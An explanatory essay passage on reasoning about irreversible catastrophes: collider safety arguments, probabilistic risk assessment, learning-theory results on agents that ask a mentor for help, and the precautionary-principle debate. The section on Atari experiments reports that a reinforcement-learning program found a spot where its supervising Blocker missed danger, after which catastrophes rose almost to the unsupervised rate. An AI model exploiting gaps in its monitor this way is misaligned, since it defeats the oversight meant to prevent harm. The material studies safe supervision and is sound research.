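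For black holes, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano based their repair on dense stars in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008). A white dwarf packs roughly the mass of the Sun into a ball about the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is denser still. Either could stop a fast black hole that would pass through our planet. Ord and colleagues summarise the argument in three steps:

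- Several physical theories predict that microscopic black holes decay quickly.
- A black hole that cosmic rays made would probably carry an electric charge, and if it could not lose the charge, ordinary matter would stop it. Cosmic rays would then already have left such black holes inside the Earth.
- If black holes were stable, neutral and able to consume the Earth quickly, they would destroy white dwarfs and neutron stars even faster. Astronomers observe stars of both kinds that are much too old for this to be happening.

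The third step does not rule out black holes that grow slowly, but these would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet. Each step gives a reason to think the Earth is safe even if the previous step is wrong.

The argument needs checking again for more powerful machines. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) applies the same approach to a proposed collider about seven times as powerful as the LHC. It rules out the production of stable, electrically charged black holes and uses white dwarfs and neutron stars to limit the other possibilities.

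The LHC has been colliding protons since 2009 without apparent harm, but some of the feared disasters would take a very long time to become noticeable. The 2026 essay estimates that a neutral strangelet at the centre of the Earth would grow for about six million years before its heat exceeded the planet's natural heat flow. The essay considers dangerous strangelets very unlikely for other reasons.

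### The chance that the argument is wrong

Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster at the LHC, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). The paper objects that the chance of physicists being wrong about such a number is far greater than the number itself.

Ord and colleagues turned this objection into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or flawed, so there are two ways the catastrophe can happen:

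P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X | A) × P(A), and the same rule applies to the second term. Therefore

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

A safety report can supply only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Suppose that a report puts this at one in a billion, that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe. Then

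P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the reported figure had been 10⁻⁴⁰, the total risk would still be about one in a million.

The danger may also be smaller than a report estimates. But when the estimate is already close to zero, the true risk can be far above it and only slightly below it. Correcting for possible mistakes matters much less for ordinary risks. If the report had put the probability at 10 per cent, the same assumptions would give 9.99 per cent.

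Retractions and medical errors give some evidence of how often arguments are flawed. Journals retract fewer than one in 10,000 biomedical papers, but Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which the rate would be between 0.1 and 1 per cent if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff give the wrong dose about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though lives depend on getting it right. None of these figures measures errors in physics reports, but one in a thousand seems a reasonable starting point for the chance that such a report is flawed.

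Longer arguments are more likely to contain an error. The strangelet analysis by Dar and colleagues had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent (1 − 0.9999³⁰), far greater than the risk the analysis was meant to rule out.

### What follows from a flaw

P(X | not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed, is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues thought people had very little idea what it was for the LHC, so they calculated how low it would need to be. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill 6.5 billion people, then P(X) must be below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, P(X | not A) would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified such a low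 figure and that the safety report should not be treated as conclusive.

One way to estimate P(X | not A) is to ask when a flaw in the argument would matter. A flaw does not create a danger, and many flaws leave the conclusion intact, as the mistaken graph in the 1946 report seems to have done. A flaw matters only if it understates the danger, it is large enough to use up the safety margin, and the feared mechanism actually works. If the chances of these three conditions were one in two, one in ten and one in fifty, P(X | not A) would be one in a thousand. These figures are invented, but people can debate each one separately, using evidence that does not depend on the original argument.

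Ord and colleagues argue that this reasoning doesn't forbid everyday acts like dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove them safe. They say there is no known way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, so holding on to it seems just as likely to cause a disaster, and the two possibilities cancel out. A particle collider is different because physicists have described specific ways it could do harm.

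A second argument for safety can greatly reduce the risk from flawed reasoning if it is independent of the first. If each argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the risk from flaws falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

Two teams that use the same data or share an unstated assumption can make the same mistake. If only a tenth of the flaws in one argument also affect the other, the chance that both are flawed is about one in 10,000 instead of one in a million. Flaws then contribute one in ten million to the estimated risk, so the second argument reduces their contribution tenfold instead of a thousandfold. The white dwarf argument is valuable mainly because it depends on observations of old stars, so it could still hold if Hawking's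 theory were wrong. A second physicist who repeated the same calculation could catch an arithmetic error, but might accept the same mistaken theory.

Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while another tries to show that there is a danger, and that each criticise the other's work. Kent suggested something similar, but with the first team arguing for safety. Either way, one team has a reason to look for a neglected reaction or missing step that a team expecting the experiment to be safe may overlook.

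The paper's own argument might also be wrong. By its calculation, someone who gives the argument only a 10 per cent chance of being right should still raise a risk estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

### Fault trees

A collider safety argument deals with a few physical mechanisms, but a nuclear power station has thousands of parts, and an accident usually happens only when several of them fail. Probabilistic risk assessment breaks such accidents into smaller failures that engineers can count.

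A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. In an invented example, a reactor's backup cooling fails if any one of these happens:

- Both of its pumps fail, with a chance of 1 in 100 each.
- A valve that both pumps need sticks shut, with a chance of 1 in 10,000.
- The outside power supply fails (1 in 1,000) and so does the emergency generator (1 in 50).

When an event needs several failures together, engineers multiply their probabilities, assuming that they are independent. When any one cause is enough, engineers add the probabilities, which is accurate if they are small. The chance that the cooling fails when the reactor needs it is therefore

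(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0001 + (0.001 × 0.02) = 0.00022

or about 1 in 4,500. An event tree works forwards from a disturbance, such as a broken pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. If the reactor needed this cooling once every ten years and its core melted whenever the cooling failed, it would suffer a meltdown about once in 45,000 years.

The result depends heavily on whether the failures are independent. Suppose one in ten pump failures comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps, which engineers call a common-cause failure. The chance that both fail rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900, and the chance that the cooling fails rises to 0.0012, more than five times the original figure. The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry caused this kind of failure by burning cables that belonged to several safety systems.

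### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

Norman Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large assessment of this kind for nuclear power. His team analysed two American reactors and estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They expected most meltdowns to release little radiation, because the containment building or other barriers would hold most of it. They estimated the chance of the worst accident, a meltdown in bad weather with a large population nearby, at one in a billion.

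A review group under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, reported on the study in 1978. It considered fault trees and event trees a sound approach and wanted regulators to use them more. But it concluded that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in their numbers, and it could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. The group found problems with the statistics, the data and the treatment of common-cause failures. It also thought the summary was a misleading account of the study. In January 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable.

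The accident at Three Mile Island two months later supported both the study's method and the reviewers' criticism. Rasmussen's team had found that small leaks and human errors contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks on which regulators had concentrated, and the accident involved a small leak through a valve and operators who misunderstood it. But American power reactors had run for only about 400 reactor-years in total by then. If the estimate of one meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of a meltdown in that time was only about 2 per cent.

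American reactors have now run for roughly 5,000 reactor-years with one large core-melt accident. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one such accident in that time would be about 22 per cent. The record is therefore consistent with the estimate but doesn't confirm it, since one accident in 5,000 reactor-years is statistically consistent with any rate from about 1 in 900 reactor-years to 1 in 200,000.

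Reactors worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and have had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At the study's rate, the expected number would be one, and the chance of three or more would be about 8 per cent. This comparison is also weak, because Chernobyl's reactor had a very different design from the two that Rasmussen's team studied. The count also depends on whether Fukushima, where three cores melted, counts as one accident or three.

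At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off outside power, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators. An analyst who multiplied the chances of these two failures, as in the fault tree above, would have greatly underestimated the danger, because the earthquake caused both.

The possibility of a flawed argument matters most when the estimated risk is smallest. If there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that a model has missed something that would cause the worst accident once in 10,000 years on average, this adds one in ten million to the annual risk. That is a hundred times Rasmussen's estimate of one in a billion for the worst accident, but a 500th of his estimate for a meltdown of any kind.

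Modern models include far more equipment than Rasmussen's, which should leave fewer gaps. Epstein, who built such models professionally, complains that they have become too large for anyone to review properly. He thinks engineers learn most from building a model and questioning its assumptions, and that the final number matters less. In the fault tree above, for instance, a third pump of the same design would add little protection, because the maintenance mistake that disabled the first two could disable it too. A pump of a different design, with a separate maintenance crew, would help much more. Engineers can see this even if every probability in the tree is wrong by a factor of three.

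## What learning theory proves when one error cannot be repaired

A fault tree is useful because engineers already know roughly what each part of a reactor does. Someone who knows much less has to learn about a system while using it, and may make an irreversible mistake before finding out which actions are dangerous. Learning theory, a field between mathematics and computer science, studies what such a learner is guaranteed to achieve. The learner is usually a computer program that chooses actions.

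### Regret and recoverable errors

In online learning, the program makes a series of decisions, and all of them count, including the early ones. Researchers measure its performance by regret, which is the total reward a good strategy would have earned minus the total the program earned. If the regret after *T* decisions is √T, it grows from 10 after 100 decisions to 100 after 10,000, but the regret per decision falls from 0.1 to 0.01. The usual goal is for regret per decision to fall towards zero.

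A program can meet that goal while making any number of errors, provided they become rarer. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) points out that most algorithms with this guarantee essentially try every possible behaviour and see what works. The algorithms can do this because the theory assumes no error does lasting harm. Some models assume the program can always get from any state to any other, and others return it to the starting point after each attempt.

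Those assumptions rule out trap states, from which the learner cannot return to the better states it has left. In an invented example, a program chooses between two actions 1,000 times. Action A always gives a reward of 0.5. Action B either gives a reward of 1 every time or breaks the program, so that it gets no reward from then on. The program can find out which only by trying B.

If somebody could repair the program after each decision, trying B once would add at most 0.5 to its regret. Without repairs, the regret is 500 if the program tries B at the start and B is harmful, or if it never tries B and B is good. Switching to B halfway through gives a regret of 250 in either case. No matter when the program first tries B, the regrets in the two cases add up to 500, so at least one of them is 250 or more. In a longer run, the regret per decision is still at least 0.25 in one of the cases.

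### Why trying everything is fatal

One response is to lower the standard and judge the program only on how well it does from its current position. A program in a trap then counts as perfect, since nothing it could do would improve its position. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this standard leads to disaster, assuming that no course of action in the real environment leads to almost perfect rewards for ever. Their result covers agents (programs that act and receive rewards) whose performance eventually approaches the best possible from their current position, in every environment that a computer could simulate.

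The proof begins with a course of action that the agent has tried, say, ten times and then given up. A computer could simulate an environment that has behaved exactly like the real one so far but gives the maximum reward forever after the eleventh try. An agent that never makes the eleventh try would do badly there, so it would not meet the standard in every environment. An agent that meets the standard therefore has to keep repeating every course of action as long as the opportunity keeps returning.

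If one of those courses has a one-in-a-thousand chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 10,000 tries is less than 0.005 per cent. The agent can avoid destruction only if it loses every recognisable opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call this loss incapacitation, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have such opportunities. They note that, as mental hospitals know, even a pen gives a person one.

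The theorem gives no date for the disaster, which might take longer than anyone cares about. It also depends on a very demanding standard, under which the agent may not dismiss any possibility that a computer could simulate. An agent that simply maximises its expected reward can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, a safe action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date, if ever, and 1 afterwards. The second action is worth trying at the start, but if it has still yielded nothing at step 100, the value of another try is at most 0.46, so the agent should stick to the safe action.

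An agent that stops may miss something wonderful. One of the paper's authors recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing a huge benefit every day.

Cohen and colleagues also designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a human pilot or surgeon. It hands over control more often when it expects to learn more from the mentor's exploration. In the long run, it performs at least as well as the mentor and hands over control less and less. One of Mentee's designers gave the practical lesson in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." He would leave exploration to a person or some other trusted entity. Mentee is an idealised design because it has to weigh every environment that a computer could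 simulate.

### What a mentor can guarantee

Plaut and colleagues wanted a guarantee that did not require such a calculation. In their model, the program faces a new situation at each step and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability μ of avoiding catastrophe at that step. The program never observes μ, because in reality people see only whether a disaster happened, not how likely it was. The chance of getting through *T* steps is the product

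μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Over a long run, even a small average risk per step can therefore make disaster likely. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the mentor's chance of getting through all the steps minus the program's chance. They require regret to approach zero as runs get longer, while the program asks for help in a shrinking share of steps.

The program also needs some way to apply what the mentor showed it to situations the mentor has not seen. Let *m(x)* be the mentor's action in situation *x*. Plaut and colleagues assume that, for any two situations *x* and *x′*,

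|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′)

This means an action the mentor chose in one situation is almost as safe in a similar situation as the right action there. The number *L* limits how fast the added risk can grow as the situations become less alike. If *L* is 0.5 and two situations are 0.01 apart, borrowing the mentor's action adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

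The first theorem shows that if the mentor's behaviour can follow any pattern, a program that asks the mentor for help in a shrinking share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even when the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the program can't learn anything about the next section from the mentor's choice in this one.

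Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the program asks 1,000 times. At least 9,000 sections never contain a question, so the program has to guess there and is wrong about half the time, or in roughly 450,000 steps. With *L* equal to 1, a wrong action has an average risk of 1 in 40,000, so the program's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000. Asking 10,000 times could solve this problem, but the worst case would then have more sections. As long as questions become rare compared with steps, a problem can have too many sections to ask about and still enough steps for the small risks to add up.

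The second theorem is a positive result for cases where the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that a program could learn if errors were harmless. For example, suppose the mentor always acts when some measurement exceeds a fixed limit, and the limit has 1,024 possible values. At each step, the program can choose what most of the values consistent with its observations so far imply. Every mistake it learns about eliminates at least half of those values, so it makes at most ten such mistakes. The theorem also covers much larger sets of possible rules that are learnable in a similar sense.

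The algorithm in the proof asks the mentor at random times to find out which rules fit. This limits the number of mistakes. It also asks whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the proposed action. This limits how dangerous each mistake can be. The total added risk is at most the number of mistakes multiplied by the risk of each.

If situations differ in only one respect, and constant and logarithmic factors are ignored, a run of a million steps allows about 100 mistakes, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000, for a total risk of 1 per cent. The program asks for help in about 10 per cent of steps. A run of a billion steps allows about 1,000 mistakes, but each has a risk of only 1 in a million, so the total risk falls to 0.1 per cent. The program then asks in about 3 per cent of steps. The longer run is safer because the program can ask more questions in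 total, and so can require a closer match before acting alone.

This result requires the similarity assumption. If every departure from the mentor's choice were fatal, the program would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues show that it could not guarantee this even when the mentor follows a fairly simple kind of rule.

### When actions change what comes next

The 2024 model compares the program and the mentor on the same series of situations, and avoiding catastrophe is the only goal. A surgeon or a driver must also complete a task, and each action changes the situations that follow. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to such cases. It compares the total rewards of the program and the mentor when both start from the same place and follow their own paths, so a program no longer counts as successful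 just because it does as well as it can after falling into a trap. If the mentor takes an action that earns a reward of 1 at every later step and the program falls into a trap that earns nothing, the program's regret after *T* steps is *T* − 1.

The proof reuses the earlier guarantee. Suppose the program's mistakes over the whole run add at most δ to the probability of ending up somewhere worse than the mentor would. The program could then lose at most the whole run's reward, so its expected loss is at most about *T* × δ. The algorithm makes δ approach zero as *T* grows, so the loss per step also approaches zero. This works only because δ covers the whole run, and a small average risk per step would not be enough.

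Plaut and colleagues believe this may be the first proof that a program can earn high rewards and gradually stop needing help in an unknown, unlimited environment where errors may be irreversible. They also say the algorithm is not ready for practical use, partly because of the number of questions it asks. Again ignoring constants, the bound on the share of steps that need a question falls to a tenth after about 10,000 steps if situations differ in one respect, but only after about 10²² steps if they differ in ten. Giving the program a set of recorded examples at the start could greatly reduce the number of questions.

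The algorithm must also measure perfectly how similar two situations are. Reliably recognising an unfamiliar situation is still a major open problem, and a program that fails to recognise one will act when it should have asked for help.

### Human supervision in Atari games

Several years earlier, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tried a simpler form of supervision in *Trial without Error*. They trained programs to play three Atari video games and declared one outcome in each game a catastrophe. In Pong, for example, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame and replaced any catastrophic move with a safe one. The researchers then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate the person's decisions, and it took over the supervision.

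Unsupervised programs caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With supervision, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for causing the catastrophe.

Road Runner, a game in which a coyote chases a bird, was harder. Dying on the first level counted as a catastrophe, but a program could score more by dying at the right moment and repeating that level than by moving on to the second. An early Blocker prevented most deaths for about 16 million frames. The program then began waiting for the coyote in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker apparently failed to detect the danger, and deaths rose almost to the unsupervised rate. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the training examples, the rate fell to one death in 10,000 frames, compared with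 one in 200 without supervision.

They also tested whether a large penalty could replace the Blocker. The penalised programs caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones but never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because later learning overwrote what the programs had learned about avoiding catastrophes. Even after a program had mastered the game, its probability of choosing a catastrophic move varied between one in a billion and 30 per cent. If the catastrophe had been real, the program could not have repeated the error to relearn the lesson.

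Saunders and colleagues estimated the cost of supervision as

human time = (time per observation) × (observations per attempted catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed for training)

For Pong this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The time was short because a beginner attempts the catastrophe often, about once in 166 observations. A program that had already learned to avoid it would attempt it about once in 100,000 observations, and the same training would take about 110 days. For a game with many rooms to explore, the estimate was at least a year. The experiment also included only catastrophes that the person could prevent at the last moment, so it did not test errors that become irreversible long before anyone sees the harm.

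One remedy Saunders and colleagues suggested was to call on the person only in unfamiliar situations. They also identified the main difficulty, which is that the method must never miss a new kind of catastrophe. The later theorems give conditions under which this remedy works.

### Acting only near familiar situations

A mentor may be too expensive or too slow to reach. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) replaces the mentor with the option of doing nothing. At each step the program can abstain, which always gives a reward of zero, or follow a policy that already works well in familiar situations. The reward for acting is at most 1, but the possible loss has no limit. Like the models with a mentor, this one assumes that similar situations have similar results, so the possible loss grows with distance from a familiar starting point where acting is known to give a positive reward.

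Some caution is provably necessary. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an algorithm that always acts on the first step can have infinite expected regret. But caution is not always enough. If every situation is far from the starting point, an algorithm cannot safely find out whether acting would be beneficial, and no algorithm can guarantee that its regret per step will approach zero.

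Their own algorithm draws a boundary around the starting point and abstains everywhere outside it. Inside, it divides the situations into small groups and acts in each group until the results show that acting there does harm, after which it always abstains in that group. The radius of the boundary is the natural logarithm of the number of steps, so it is about 14 for a million steps and 21 for a billion. If losses grow by 1 for each unit of distance, an error near the boundary in the million-step run loses at most about 14, which is bad but small compared with what the program might gain in a million steps.

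The program gives up everything it might have gained outside the boundary, and it learns nothing there because abstaining doesn't show what acting would have done. The loss can be large when strange situations are common. Suppose the share of situations beyond a distance *r* is 1/r. The program would abstain in at least 7 per cent of steps in a run of a million, and in about 5 per cent in a run of a billion.

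Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is irreparable in every case, because a long enough run could make up for any loss. Their algorithm therefore keeps trial and error within limits where the learner can recover from its errors, as a survivable test does. It doesn't provide a way to learn about a true trap state, from which the learner could never recover, however long the run.

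### Hazards that nobody has met

None of these methods lets a program discover a fatal danger by itself. Each guarantee depends on knowledge of what is safe, which comes from a mentor, a default action known to be safe, or an assumption about which situations are alike. If nobody has met the hazard before, that knowledge may be missing or wrong.

A mentor can sometimes protect a learner from a danger that the mentor does not know about. Cohen and colleagues observe that people may never carry out some very dangerous series of actions because it is complicated and unfamiliar, even though they would not recognise the danger if they saw it. A program that copies such a person avoids the danger too, but if the program acts freely while the person watches for trouble, the person would have no reason to intervene. Supervision of the kind used in the Atari experiments therefore offers less protection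 against unknown hazards than imitation does.

Imitation fails when the mentor's ordinary behaviour is dangerous. A program that had learned to fly the Comet by copying BOAC's pilots would have pressurised the cabin as they did, and the cabin would still have burst. Its regret would have been zero, because the mentor would have crashed too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid a high-stakes use of AI if no one can act as a reliably safe mentor for it. The problem is most severe for something nobody has done before, such as the first operation of an AI powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

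The assumption about similarity can fail when danger appears suddenly. Two lumps of enriched uranium may differ by only a few grams, yet only the heavier one sustains a chain reaction. Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder case, in which the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray is wider than 3 millimetres. They reply that a good description of the X-rays would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres as very different. That is reasonable for a doctor who knows about the jump, but someone who had never heard of a chain reaction would have no reason to describe the two lumps as different. Choosing a very large *L* to allow for sudden jumps does not help much, because the guaranteed limit on the risk grows in proportion to *L*.

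Abstaining protects against an unknown hazard if only action can trigger it. It does nothing against a disease or an asteroid that arrives anyway. In policy debates over caution, people often disagree about whether waiting is safe. Even for a single machine, the safe default depends on the circumstances. A driverless car that stops whenever its surroundings look unfamiliar would be safe in an empty car park, but not on a railway crossing.

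## When to wait and when to proceed

Waiting can be dangerous for governments, as it is for a driverless car stopped on a railway crossing. If they forbid a new technology until somebody proves it safe, people remain exposed to existing dangers that the technology might have reduced. The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky thought governments were making this mistake more and more often. His critics replied that the argument fails for the worst dangers, because learning about those from experience would do too much harm.

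### The case against trial without error

On 1 April 1979, four days after the accident at Three Mile Island, Wildavsky wrote a letter to *American Scientist* defending an article in which he had said that avoiding all risk was the highest risk of all. In the letter, *Trial Without Error* (1979), he argued that his opponents would allow only trials guaranteed against error. Nobody can give that guarantee for anything new, and he thought the steam engine would never have passed such a test.

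Wildavsky argues that fewer trials leave more faults undiscovered. Skipping a trial can also leave an older hazard in place. Suppose an old heater design kills 1,000 people a year, while a new design would kill 400 in its first year and 100 a year once engineers had corrected its faults. Over five years the old design would kill 5,000 people and the new one 800, so banning the new one would result in 4,200 more deaths. Officials who approved the new heater would get the blame for the 400 deaths in its first year, but nobody could identify the people who died because of a ban.

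He also thought prediction was too unreliable to replace experience, because people can imagine far more harms than ever happen. If regulators spent $1 million guarding against each of 1,000 possible harms and only ten would have happened, preventing each of those ten would cost $100 million, even if every precaution worked. People would have less money left to deal with a harm that nobody had imagined.

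Wildavsky called predicting and preventing harm anticipation. Resilience is the capacity to absorb harm, recover and learn from it. It depends on resources such as money, knowledge and organisation, which help against many kinds of harm. Wildavsky (1980) observed in *Richer is Safer* that safety from accidents and disease had risen along with industry and wealth between 1870 and 1970, except possibly at the highest levels of wealth. *Risk and Safety*, by Wildavsky and Wildavsky, cites an estimate that a 15 per cent rise in income reduces a middle-aged factory worker's risk of death about as much as removing every hazard from his workplace. Such comparisons can exaggerate the effect of money, because good health also makes it easier to earn more.

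The sociologist James Short reviewed Wildavsky's main book on the subject, *Searching for Safety* (1988), in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). He pointed out that governments had helped make people healthier by monitoring public health, which involves a good deal of anticipation. He also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to who received them. The distribution matters because people who suffer from someone else's error may get little comfort from the lesson.

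### When Wildavsky accepted anticipation

Wildavsky still saw a place for anticipation. In his letter he proposed guarding against only the most likely or most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they occurred. He would have limited nuclear power if it had been about to dominate the energy industry, because a country with several sources of energy can cope with the failure of one. In *Searching for Safety* he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

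Wildavsky and Wildavsky say that anticipation works only when people know what the harm would be, how likely it is and how to prevent it without making things worse. In Short's summary, Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people could predict a change well and knew what to do about it. If only one of these conditions held, he still favoured resilience.

A large asteroid heading for Earth could meet these conditions. Astronomers can often calculate an orbit years ahead, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a small asteroid by crashing a spacecraft into it. A catastrophe caused by a new technology usually does not meet the conditions, because nobody has a reliable estimate of its probability. Wildavsky's rule would then favour resilience, even though nobody can recover from human extinction.

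Part of his reasoning also assumes that the learner survives. Under what he called the rule of sacrifice, the stability of a whole system depends on its parts taking risks. For example, individual companies can fail while others learn from them and the economy adapts. The rule does not hold if one part's failure can destroy the whole.

A society may not want to risk a failure even if it would survive one. Ale, Hartford and Slater (2019) ask in *Variability* whether people should accept a bridge with a substantial chance of collapsing just because they could rebuild it.

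Wildavsky favored resilience because he thought that anticipation often fails and that resilience usually does better. After an existential catastrophe, resilience is useless, so even unreliable anticipation may be the better choice. His objection about cost still applies, though, because people can imagine endlessly many existential catastrophes and can't guard against them all.

### The case for precaution

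In *No Moral Nukes* (1980), the philosopher Robert Goodin argued against learning by trial and error in nuclear power. His conditions for the method were close to those Morone and Woodhouse later set out, but he used them to decide whether to adopt a technology at all. Nuclear power did not meet them, because a reactor accident might be very large and leaking waste might harm people long before anyone noticed.

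The philosopher Hans Jonas wanted a new ethical rule for technologies that could affect all of humanity. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979, he told people to act so that the effects are "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life" (quoted in *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas' works*, 2004). He thought people may gamble with their own lives but not with the existence of humanity. Evolution can tolerate mistakes because it proceeds in many small steps, whereas modern technology takes a few enormous ones.

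Jonas recommended a "heuristics of fear", which *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith* in the Claremont Review of Books contrasts with unlimited trust in technological progress. Under this rule, people should imagine the worst effects of a technology, partly because they often recognise what they value only when they see it threatened. They should also give predictions of disaster more weight than predictions of success. The rule is hard to apply because it sets no threshold for how plausible a threat must be before people have to act on it.

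Many laws and treaties include some version of the precautionary principle. Under the version San Francisco adopted in 2003, officials facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage to people or nature may not treat a lack of full scientific certainty as a sufficient reason to postpone protective measures. Wildavsky and Wildavsky object that supporters of the principle assume what they need to prove, that a regulation will do more good than harm. That is a fair criticism of anyone who ignores the harm a ban can do, but the San Francisco rule doesn't require officials to ignore it. The rule removes one excuse for delay, and officials can still weigh a measure's benefits against its drawbacks.

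### When precaution forbids every choice

Cass Sunstein criticised stronger versions of the precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). A rule against any action that might cause serious harm may also forbid regulation, because regulation can cause serious harm too, and even doing nothing would break the rule. He thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice some of the risks and overlook others.

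In September 2011 the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team had made a version of the H5N1 bird flu virus that spread easily between mammals. The researchers wanted to know how easily the virus could become a greater threat in nature. Rozell (2020) reports in *Dangerous Science* that estimates of H5N1's death rate in people range from 1 to 60 per cent. Critics feared that the research could help terrorists or cause a pandemic through an accident. But stopping it might have left the world less prepared for a natural pandemic, so a rule against taking any chance of a pandemic would have forbidden both continuing the research and stopping it.

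Some philosophers have tried to rescue the principle by limiting when it applies. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner recommended choosing the option with the least bad worst outcome, but only under certain conditions:

- People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the result that the cautious option guarantees.
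- The other options could have unacceptable results.
- The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

The bird flu dispute does not meet Gardiner's test, because stopping the research did not guarantee an acceptable result. Sunstein also accepts a special principle for catastrophes, as long as people count the costs of a precaution and any new risks it creates. These limits address much of his objection to the broader principle, but people can still disagree about which outcomes are realistic and how much they would give up by waiting.

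### What waiting is worth

Economists can put a value on waiting when it lets people learn more before making an irreversible choice. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how in a 1974 paper about whether to develop a natural area, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Henry found that planners make irreversible choices too often if they replace uncertain outcomes with their average.

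Suppose a project can run for two periods. With probability 0.9 it is safe and yields 10 in each period, and with probability 0.1 it is dangerous and causes an irreversible loss of 100, whenever it starts. Starting now is worth

0.9 × (10 + 10) − 0.1 × 100 = 8

Now suppose that people wait for one period and find out for certain whether the project is dangerous. They then start only if it is safe, and earn 10 in the period that remains. Waiting is worth

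0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

so they should wait. If waiting taught them nothing, starting in the second period would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100, or −1. They would do better never to start, so the value of waiting would fall to 0 and starting now would look better.

Arrow and Fisher's quasi-option value is the value that learning adds to waiting, which here is 9 − 0, or 9. Starting at once is worth 8, so a planner who ignores the quasi-option value and counts waiting as worth 0 will start, while one who includes it will wait.

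The result depends on the loss being irreversible. If people could stop a dangerous project after the first period and repair all the damage for 10, starting now would be worth 17 (0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 10). They would lose less by learning from the project than by waiting, as Wildavsky would have expected.

It also depends on how much people learn. Suppose that a study detects a dangerous project with probability *d* and never raises a false alarm. If people wait for the study and proceed when it finds nothing, the value is

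0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × (1 − d) × 100 = 10d − 1

Waiting is worth more than 8 only if *d* is above 0.9. A study that detected 80 per cent of dangerous projects would make waiting worth 7, so it would not justify the delay.

A pause does not by itself produce such a study. In January 2012 leading influenza laboratories agreed to pause their H5N1 research voluntarily until there were new guidelines. This gave the American government time to write some, which it issued in February 2013. But Rozell explains that a formal analysis of the risks and benefits, commissioned during the years of debate, did not settle the controversy. He argues that such analyses involve value judgements and are more useful for designing safer research than for deciding whether to allow it.

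### When the loss would end everything

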